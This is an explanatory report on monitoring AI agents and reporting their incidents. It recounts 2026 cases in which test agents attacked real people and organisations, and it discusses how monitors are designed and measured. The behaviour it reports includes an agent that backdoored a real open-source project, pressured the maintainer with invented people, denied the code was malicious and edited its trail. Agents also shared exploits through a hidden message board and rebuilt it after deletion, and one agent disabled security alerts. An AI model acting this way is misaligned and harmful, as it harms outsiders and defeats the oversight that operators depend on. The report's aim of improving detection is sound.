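# Monitoring anomalous AI agent behaviour and sharing reports of it

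## What counts as anomalous agent behaviour, and who sees it

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Its operator, the person or organisation running it, sets a task and limits, and sometimes the agent acts outside them. Monitoring means noticing when this happens. Incident reporting means telling those who need to know, such as the people affected, the model's developer, a government body and other organisations that run similar agents. Both became urgent in 2026, when agents being tested reached the systems of real companies and public bodies, and in some cases nobody noticed for months.

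### Agents, runs and test environments

An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers and stops. Software around the model, called scaffolding, passes it the operator's instructions. The model writes text, which may include a request to use a tool (a tool call), for instance to open a web page or run a command. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next step. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is finished or the run reaches a time or cost limit.

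A run is one attempt at one task, and its transcript is the step-by-step record of instructions, model output, tool calls and results. Suppose a company asks an agent to match supplier invoices against its ledger. The transcript opens with the request and any rules, such as an instruction to work only in the invoices folder. It then shows a command to list the folder, the list of files, a note by the model that one invoice has no match, a search of the ledger, and so on. Real transcripts are long. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, scanned around 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, or about 100 each. At ten seconds a message, one person would need some 11,000 hours to read them, so software has to do most of the reading.

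A single test run without anomalous behaviour also proves little. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US standards agency NIST, that an agent may do different things when given the same task twice. Evaluators therefore repeat their tests. An evaluator is anyone who tests a model, whether its developer, a contracted firm, a non-profit or a government institute. Evaluators usually test an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that separates it from their other systems. To measure hacking skill, they build a cyber range, a simulated network containing a target such as a protected piece of data. The agent can then attempt something dangerous without, in principle, hurting anyone.

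An agent can go badly out of bounds without escaping its sandbox if the sandbox's builders leave it connected to the outside world. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which the institute tested seven models on two cyber ranges over 122 runs. The institute switched off the developers' filters against misuse and left internet access open, partly so that agents could download tools. No agent tried to break into AISI's own systems, but in 10 runs agents used the internet connection to act against real people and organisations.

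Most agents work outside laboratories. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were meant for unconstrained environments. Testing agents before release cannot replace monitoring them in use. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

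### Anomaly, near miss and incident

Anomalous behaviour is any action by an agent outside the task, permissions or limits its operator set, whether or not it causes harm. An agent assigned to process invoices behaves anomalously if it opens the payroll folder and reads a file, even if it then returns to its work. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, the agent prepares a payment for an overdue invoice, but the clerk who must approve every transfer rejects it. An incident is an event in which an agent's behaviour caused harm or crossed an important boundary. The same payment would be an incident if no clerk had to approve it and the money left the account.

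Access rights do not settle whether an agent's behaviour is anomalous. In the payroll example, the agent's account could open the folder, but its task gave it no reason to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, makes the same distinction with a research agent that may inspect code but may not contact the project's maintainer. Often nobody has written the limit down. AISI had not told its agents not to use their internet access against real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Somebody then has to judge what the operator intended, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

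Formal definitions of an incident also differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts a near miss as one kind of incident. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, which now call advanced AI "super intelligence", separate near misses from incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Their guidance can treat a significant breach of the operator's limits as an incident even when it affects no outsider.

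### Three causes that look alike from outside

If an AI agent pays £9,000 to an account that nobody in the accounts department recognises, the bank statement won't show why. An attacker may have sent a fake invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay it, a technique known as prompt injection. An employee may have connected the agent to the live bank instead of the practice one and told it that every payment was simulated. Or the agent may have paid without any tampering or faulty instructions, because that was the quickest way to make the ledger balance.

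The remedy depends on the cause. An attack calls for better screening of what the agent reads, and a wrong connection calls for checks on the set-up. If the agent acted without being instructed to, the model's training and the limits around it need review. This last cause is the most likely to concern everyone else who uses the same model.

NIST, NSA and CISA build this separation into their definition of a "control incident", which covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. An action that results from prompt injection, or from a backdoor deliberately built into the model, counts as instructed and so is not the primary cause of a control incident. Human error does not exclude an event from the definition, since the agencies list an agent exploiting a misconfiguration as a possible control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI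 agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga objects that leaving out prompt injection creates a serious blind spot for affected companies. The objection has some merit. The distinction helps whoever must decide what to repair, but the cause may be unknown when the behaviour is discovered. A reporting channel that accepted only one cause would require an investigation before anyone could file a report.

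Anomalous behaviour can also have several causes at once. In several of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within the intended scope. Operator error may explain those runs, but in others agents went out of bounds even though they had all the instructions they needed. AISI treats the configuration, the difficulty of the task and the agent's persistence as joint contributors, which seems right. Reaching that view required access to both the prompts and the transcripts.

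### Who holds which part of the record

| Party | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Transcripts of its own tests; training details; earlier versions of the model | Customers' use of the model, unless they monitor it and pass on what they find; copies of open models on other people's machines |
| Contracted evaluator | Logs, prompts and network settings of the tests it ran | Training details; other evaluators' results |
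| Government institute | Logs of its own tests on the models it receives | Models it did not receive; most ordinary use |
| Company using a vendor's agent | Audit logs of its own accounts, cloud services and databases | The agent's full transcript, which stays with the vendor |
| Affected outsider | Traffic, messages, damage | Whose agent it was, why it acted, often whether an agent was involved at all |

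Outsiders are in the weakest position to recognise anomalous agent behaviour. In July 2026 the Philadelphia police received a tip about an unsolved homicide through a web form, with the name and contact fields blank. They learned that an AI model had written it when the model's developer, Anthropic, told them in October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Nothing in the form identified the sender as an agent. Researchers have proposed identifiers that would tie an action to a particular agent, but Rao and colleagues describe these as neither standardised nor mature.

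AISI, a government institute, sees more, but its access to advanced models depends on voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. A party that wants to share its part of the record may not be free to, because activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids it to share without consent, and developers have made privacy commitments to business customers.

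Sometimes both organisations involved in an incident report it. In October 2026, agents being tested at the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI, and the two organisations published their own accounts on the same day. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, stresses that no regulator required either to publish.

Because the record is split in this way, no single party can tell whether an event is isolated. The police had one false tip and no way to know whether other forces had received any. AISI knew that 10 of its 122 runs went wrong, but it had chosen unusually permissive conditions and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Even a developer that has every transcript of its own tests cannot see those of its rivals.

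Some arithmetic shows how much this matters for rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does a certain thing once in every 10,000 runs, and ten organisations each examine 5,000 runs. Any one of them has about a 61% chance of seeing no case at all and only a 9% chance of seeing two or more. Most of those that see anything will see it once and may well put it down to a fluke. If the ten pool their findings, they can expect five cases between them, and the chance of at least two rises to 96%. (This assumes comparable runs and monitors that never miss, neither of which is realistic.)

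Older industries have met the same problem by collecting reports from many kinds of witness. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the US aviation regulator received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. The case for gathering several partial views is, if anything, stronger for AI agents, because an agent's false tip looks like any other tip, while witnesses can recognise a bird strike.

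### The missing method and the missing channel

Nobody has yet agreed on how to monitor agents so that an outsider can trust the result. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops in 2025, whose participants included people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They found no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools, and one participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Conventional security monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss prompt injection or unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. AISI's case was discovered because general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, which disguises where traffic comes from. That monitoring might not have flagged an agent doing the same things over an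 ordinary connection.

It is reasonable to doubt that one monitoring method could work for every agent, since what is normal for a coding agent would be alarming in one that answers customers' emails. But organisations could run different monitors and still agree on how to measure what each one catches and misses. As of November 2026, that work was mostly still to be done. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* lists monitoring, logging and information sharing among the subjects the agency still plans to examine.

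The other gap is the lack of a common channel for reports. NIST's slides from a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish two functions such a channel might have. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. Both exist in part. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance from the three agencies asks organisations to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with centres at NIST and the NSA. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that a White House task force has put an official in charge of designing a process for laboratories to flag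 incidents. The EU and some US states have legal reporting requirements. Yet GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, concludes that current regimes do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry.

Public reports of agent incidents often lack important details. The security company Manifold, which sells protection for AI systems and so has an interest in the subject, collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% included a full account of the root cause and 12% the exact model and version. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database each apply their own criteria. SC Media's commentary *Defend AI together, or fail alone* adds that recurring failures are hard to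 recognise when every company describes its incidents differently.

Each gap makes the other worse. Suppose two developers' agents each go out of bounds 20 times in the same number of runs. One developer's monitor catches 60% of cases, so it reports 12, while the other's catches 10%, so it reports 2. A reader of the two reports would conclude that the first developer's agents go out of bounds six times as often, although only the monitors differ. The developer with the better monitor would also suffer more damage to its reputation. Figures collected through a shared channel would be misleading unless developers had comparable detection.

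Monitors also can't improve much while cases stay private. To learn what a monitor misses, its builders need examples of real misbehaviour found by other means, and each organisation has few of its own. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a small example of how outside contact can help. The company searched around 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in July. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened*, the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic found it in August while preparing material to share with METR, an outside research organisation.

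## How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI discovered its own incident within three days, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had attacked another company. All three organisations had records of what the agents had done. How quickly they discovered the incidents depended mostly on whether anyone had a reason to check those records.

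### Three days in July at AISI

UK AISI carried out the 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, as part of comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It used Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations for security work, in 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. UK AISI later counted 19 separate actions in the 10 runs that went out of bounds. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

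Most of the 19 belong to a single line of activity that one Mythos 5 agent pursued for about 34 hours. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that it began when the agent searched the open internet for anything connected with its exercise and found a software project whose name happened to match a keyword from the range's theme. The project and its developers had nothing to do with AISI. The agent wrongly reasoned that malicious code added to the project would end up on a machine inside the range, so it submitted a code change on GitHub, which hosts the project. It also invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the change, sent files to real developers and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools.

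People outside AISI noticed the agent's activity before it had finished. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used a second account to vouch for itself, but the maintainer refused the change. Another member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram in AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a scholarly study of AI misalignment, credits the maintainer and the person who opened the code with preventing harm. Neither had any obvious reason to connect the GitHub account with AISI.

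AISI learned of the attack from its security monitoring, which flagged data leaving a test system through Tor on the morning of 28 July. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared a security incident, ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models under test and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, as Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports. It told GitHub and contacted other affected parties, then published its own account on 4 August.

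Working out what had happened took much longer than stopping it. The 122 runs contained over 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security vendor NSFOCUS. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading, then extended the search to the roughly 40,000 older transcripts that iTnews mentions.

Besides the faulty prompts, the hard task and the agent's persistence, AISI names two of its own choices as causes, leaving internet access open and running the evaluation without a live monitor. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating in a test is much milder than deceiving a stranger, but the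 finding gave AISI some warning that agents would ignore the intended route.

Willison found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had combined internet access with disabled filters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. A test of dangerous capabilities may need permissive conditions, and those conditions are a strong reason to monitor it live.

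### What AISI found later, and what it changed

At first, one possible innocent explanation was that the agent believed everyone it dealt with was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up paper, notes that Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" in its reasoning. To test this explanation, AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation, but the rate of attacks did not fall. In several cases the model agreed that an attack would be harmful and then proceeded.

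Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models, so a simple mistake about the setting can't fully explain the behaviour. AISI's experts stress in Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* that a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may mistake a harmful action for a harmless one if the reasoning describes the victim as simulated.

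In August AISI announced three main changes:

- **Internet access.** Staff must justify it for each evaluation, and the cyber ranges get finer network controls, which AISI already used in all its other evaluations.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions that are out of scope.
- **Test design.** Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its remit and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended route to a solution works.

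*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* confirms that AISI has since developed and deployed monitoring during evaluations. Punto Informatico reports that the institute has also decided to run future evaluations without internet access, which goes further than the August plan. That would close the route these agents used, but it would also make the evaluations somewhat less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

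### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had been in contact with one another for weeks before they attacked anyone. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI researchers said that agents under test had used an internal store of software packages as a message board to share exploits, login credentials and assignments, Scientific American reports. The messages went back to May. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

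Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI gives the date of its finding, 20 July, in its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The messages could easily escape attention because agents ordinarily write files to a package store, and a reviewer with only one agent's transcript may see nothing wrong. The pattern shows when someone compares many agents' activity or looks at what has accumulated in the shared store. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in AISI's incident, when one of its agents left accounts and instructions in public places and later agents found and used them.

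The agents at OpenAI also continued to collaborate after they were discovered. The company rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents re-created the board by another method. Whoever finds such a channel has to keep checking for new ones after closing it.

### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old records. The three it disclosed on 30 July dated from April onwards, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The agents were doing exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

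In the worst of the three, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth incident occurred in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

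The four incidents comprised seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic. A live monitor would have had hours to catch them, but the company relied on searching the transcripts afterwards. Its first search missed the January incident because the AI agent assigned to pick out tests with possible internet access overlooked one set.

Anthropic then ran a much broader scan of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This result is only partly reassuring, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner and involved the same kind of error, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan. Finding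 them again is therefore little evidence of how well the scan would detect a different kind of incident.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It now says that it was in a hurry to disclose and should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. I don't fault it for hurrying, because the affected companies needed to know about the break-ins before anyone could determine what the models had believed.

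### One contractor, several developers

The fault Anthropic discovered was part of a wider problem at Irregular, an outside firm that runs security tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A week after Anthropic's July disclosure, Meta reported that a testing error had given one of its models internet access. The model had then exploited a vulnerability at another company. A spokesperson for Irregular told ComplexDiscovery that the Meta case came from the same problem in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that OpenAI also disclosed an incident at Irregular in August and said the firm had told it of related incidents at other laboratories. Google's case arose at Irregular as well.

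Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the shared problem to the name of a company the firm had invented for one exercise. Irregular had failed to notice that the name matched a real internet domain. The agents' instructions gave internal addresses for the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the agents kept to those addresses. In a handful of runs, models from different developers targeted the real domain. Irregular disabled the exercise and reviewed its logs after working on the problem with one of its customers.

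The firm gives several reasons why nobody noticed the incidents sooner. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, and the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced ones, usually after hundreds of turns. Existing monitoring tools also flag most of what the agent is supposed to do, because its task is to hack. If an advanced simulation has 500 turns, 10,000 simulations contain five million turns, nearly all of which would look alarming outside a hacking test.

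This difficulty affects some signals more than others. An attack on a real company may use the same commands as an attack on a simulated one, but the commands go to a different address. If a test is meant to be offline, any connection to a public address is suspicious, whatever the agent is doing. Checking destinations would have been much simpler than judging each command, and it might well have exposed Anthropic's incidents on the day they happened. It would have helped AISI less, because AISI's agents were allowed to use the internet.

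Irregular understandably let the customers concerned comment before it published its own account. Until then, the public saw several developers announce what looked like separate failures, with no explanation from the firm that could connect them. Irregular now calls for clearer ways for organisations to share information and plans a white paper on how to run such tests safely. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, or in an incident with the Chinese model Kimi during a test by another company, Frontier Security.

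### The delays side by side

Two further cases involved public bodies. One was the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The other was an event in June at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The table leaves out the Meta and Google cases because they have the same origin as Anthropic's.

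| Case | Boundary crossed | Began | What revealed it | Time to discovery | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | Agents used permitted internet access against real people and organisations | 25 July | Alert on Tor traffic, seen by AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | AISI, 4 August |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents left their test environment and attacked a company | Messages from May; attack 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents | 9 days from the start of the attack | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI later |
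| Anthropic, first three incidents | Agents in tests meant to be offline broke into outside systems | April onwards | Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts | Up to about 4 months | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | As above | January | Anthropic's preparation of transcripts for METR | About 7 months | Anthropic, September |
| Medicare portal | Activity at a real government website | June | Known to OpenAI in August | 1 to 3 months | OpenAI to the Australian government, 10 September |
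| Philadelphia police | False tip sent through a public web form | July | Anthropic told the police in October | About 3 months until the police knew | Anthropic |

### What the discoveries have in common

No monitor built to watch agents raised the alarm in any of the first four cases. The alarm came from a network traffic alert at AISI, a victim who went public in OpenAI's case, and a search of old files followed by a request from outside in Anthropic's. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents involved different technical failures and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". That is slightly too strong for AISI, whose general security monitoring did work in the end. The evaluators recorded a great deal but read too little of it in time.

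AISI's quick discovery was also partly luck. In a separate exercise, AISI let agents search its own research platform for weaknesses, and it reports that one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity as a security event. An organisation with only that kind of tool might have learned of the July attack from GitHub, or not at all.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, Anthropic on 30 July, AISI on 4 August and Meta within days of AISI, although the underlying events stretched back to January. Irregular writes that recent discoveries had pushed the industry into deeper investigations. The clustering of disclosures therefore reflects, at least in part, when organisations started looking, and does not show that agents' behaviour suddenly changed.

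Most of what the public knows also comes from organisations with an interest in how the incidents are portrayed. Out-Law mentions commentators who suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of staging a stunt to show off their models' power. That is implausible for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim disclosed first, and for AISI, which sells no model and had to admit a failure of its own. Still, an organisation describing its own incident chooses which details to publish. METR's independent work on the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is a partial check on that.

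### Why the cases do not yield a rate

A company can't use the rates reported for these incidents to predict how often an agent handling its invoices will misbehave. Agents went out of bounds in 8% of AISI's runs, while Irregular puts its figure below 0.01%, at least 800 times lower. These figures can both be accurate because the test conditions differed. AISI's permissive conditions and faulty prompts made this more likely, whereas most of Irregular's agents had a working simulated target and no reason to leave it.

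Comparing models on the evidence in AISI's report is risky. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, but The Hacker News points out that the report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions. The runs were also not independent, because some agents picked up accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left behind.

Purpose-built simulations are better suited to comparing models because the evaluator knows how many times each model faced the same temptation. In one AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). However, a model may act differently in a simulation than in a real environment, and Anthropic gives the same warning about its replications.

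The delays in the table are also skewed, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has discovered. The cases that would have the longest delays are missing, so an average of the listed delays would make detection look faster than it is.

The cases also don't show how common such behaviour is outside testing. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity there, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where its safeguards are on and nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Both may be right, but incidents outside testing would also be harder to find. Evaluators keep full transcripts and have now searched millions of them, whereas a company using a vendor's agent often has only its own audit logs. Anthropic accounts for two rows of the table partly because it searched so thoroughly. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or may not have searched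 for them.

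## Watching agent runs and measuring how well a monitor works

To watch for anomalous behaviour, someone first writes down what the agent is allowed to do. Software then records the agent's actions and flags any that seem out of bounds. A person reviews the flags, and someone decides whether the run may continue.

### Writing down the permitted scope

A monitor needs a defined scope to compare the agent's actions with, and a list of the agent's access rights is not enough. For the invoice agent, a usable scope would name the folders it may open, the addresses it may contact, the payments that need a clerk's approval and the actions it may never take.

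Whoever writes the scope can list what is allowed and have the monitor flag everything else, or list what is forbidden and let everything else pass. An allow-list catches actions nobody anticipated, but it interrupts a lot of legitimate work because agents constantly need files and websites that nobody thought to list. A forbid-list interrupts less, but it misses anything that nobody thought to forbid, as happened at AISI. The sensible compromise is probably to use allow-lists where few things need to be allowed, such as network addresses and login credentials, and forbid-lists elsewhere.

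An agent can misread even an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that was told by a user not to send Slack messages, took this to include monitoring notifications, and disabled security alerts. The scope should therefore say explicitly that the monitor's own alerts and logs are off limits. It also helps to write the scope before the run starts, because a reviewer who knows how the run ended will find it hard to separate actions that broke the limits from actions that only turned out badly.

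### Collecting the signals

| Signal | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Where data went, when and how much | The purpose, and often which agent sent it |
| Tool calls and results | Each command, page or file the agent requested, and what came back | The reason for the request; later effects on outside systems |
| Full transcript | The above, plus the task, the instructions and any reasoning the model wrote | Whatever the model did not write down; contact between agents |
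| Logs of the systems the agent acts on | What happened to accounts, files and databases | The agent's task and instructions |

Network traffic is easy to collect and hard for an agent to falsify, but tracing it to a particular agent can be difficult. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the traffic and still not know which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. Giving every agent its own login credential solves much of this problem but leaves many more credentials to manage.

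The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists four layers to monitor: the model, the scaffolding around it, the host machine and the network. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that the guidance leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. His company sells security services, but the point is sound, because a bank's log of a payment is independent evidence for checking the agent's own account of it. He also advises keeping records where the agent can't reach them, because agents have weakened their own monitors.

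Written reasoning is the most informative signal, but also the least dependable. It can reveal an unsafe plan even when the run ends harmlessly, but it can also mislead, as Mythos 5's talk of "personas" shows. It may also be becoming less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let an overseer catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening in the newest models, some faster than the researchers had expected.

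Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that long agent tasks strain monitoring budgets and that logs are scattered across many machines. An organisation that can't collect every signal should probably prioritise network destinations and tool calls, since it can check both without trusting what the model wrote.

### Flagging automatically

The simplest monitor is a rule, such as an alert on any connection to an address that isn't on an approved list. Rules trigger immediately, need almost no compute and produce the same result from the same input, but each one catches only what its author foresaw.

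A second approach compares an agent's activity with a baseline of normal behaviour. In a survey by the vendor Abnormal AI, reported by Help Net Security, nearly half of security professionals said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing such baselines for agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. Baselines are difficult to establish even for people. One healthcare organisation has authorised users who log in several times in three months and then not again for a year. An agent that chooses its own steps may behave even less regularly.

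The third approach is to give another language model the scope and the agent's record and ask it to judge the record against the scope. Taylor and colleagues say this is now common. A model can recognise a harmful action that no rule describes, but it makes mistakes, and each transcript it reads costs money.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports how often model judges disagreed with human annotators about whether agents had behaved safely. Government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission worked on methods for testing agents. One strand, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour, and the annotators checked the judgements. One judge disagreed with the annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%.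 In most languages the judges were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. The exercise followed two earlier ones, in November 2024 and February 2025, so current models may well judge better.

A buyer can't tell from a disagreement rate how much a monitor misses. Suppose people consider 40 of 100 runs unsafe and the judge disagrees with them on 23. If 20 of the disagreements are unsafe runs that the judge passed, it missed half of the unsafe runs. If only 3 are, it missed 7.5% but raised false alarms on a third of the safe runs. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors built from language models, reports the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, and breaks both down by the wording of the monitor's instructions and the kind of misbehaviour.

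### Reviewing flags by hand

To decide whether a flag is a false alarm, an anomaly or an incident, a reviewer needs to see the agent's assignment and earlier steps as well as the flagged action. If the invoice agent opened the payroll folder, for example, the reviewer can't classify the flag without knowing whether somebody had asked the agent to check an employee's expenses.

The reviewer can read only the flagged step, which is fast and loses context, or the whole run, which can take hours. Software can narrow the gap. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps an evaluator follow an agent's work, pick out what needs close reading and check an interpretation against the transcript. Even so, review is slow. Just over half of the respondents in Abnormal AI's survey said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to get from detecting an anomaly to finishing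 the investigation and repair. (The figure covers all unusual behaviour, by people as well as by agents.)

Reviewers also need to read some runs that nobody flagged. Otherwise they learn about the monitor's false alarms and nothing about its misses.

### Watching live or reading afterwards

The timing of a flag determines how people can respond to it. A live monitor examines actions as the agent takes them, or just before, so it can block an action, end the run or pause it for a human decision. A monitor that reads finished transcripts can only help people limit the damage and prevent a repeat. If the agent has already paid the £9,000, for example, the company must try to recover the money.

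Each live check delays the agent a little, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, an advertisement for the company's own product, lists the trade-offs as fidelity, disruption, latency and cost. It puts the extra cost of the product's cheapest mode at 1–3%, with slightly lower fidelity. If that is accurate, computing costs no longer justify running dangerous tests unmonitored. Staff may be the larger expense, because a paused agent waits until somebody responds, even at night.

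OpenAI points out that safeguards which block actions limit what it can learn about how a model would act without them. An evaluator who ends every suspicious run early will know that the agent tried something, but not how far it would have gone. A simulated target partly avoids this problem because the agent can continue without reaching real people.

Reading transcripts after a run ends lets a reviewer see the whole run, including later steps that explain earlier ones, and compare many runs. Spotting the message board at OpenAI would have required such a comparison. A better monitor can also check old transcripts later.

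A middle course is to scan unfinished runs at intervals, which avoids having to check each action before it happens. Mythos 5 pursued its main line of activity at AISI for about 34 hours, so a scan every 24 hours would have taken place at least once during that time. The monitor might not have recognised the attack, but if it had, the delay would have been hours rather than days.

UK AISI has chosen live monitoring for high-risk tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the changes promised in August were in place and that most evaluation work could resume. An organisation with low-risk agents might reasonably use live blocking only for a few clear boundaries, such as payments and unknown addresses, and review other activity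 later.

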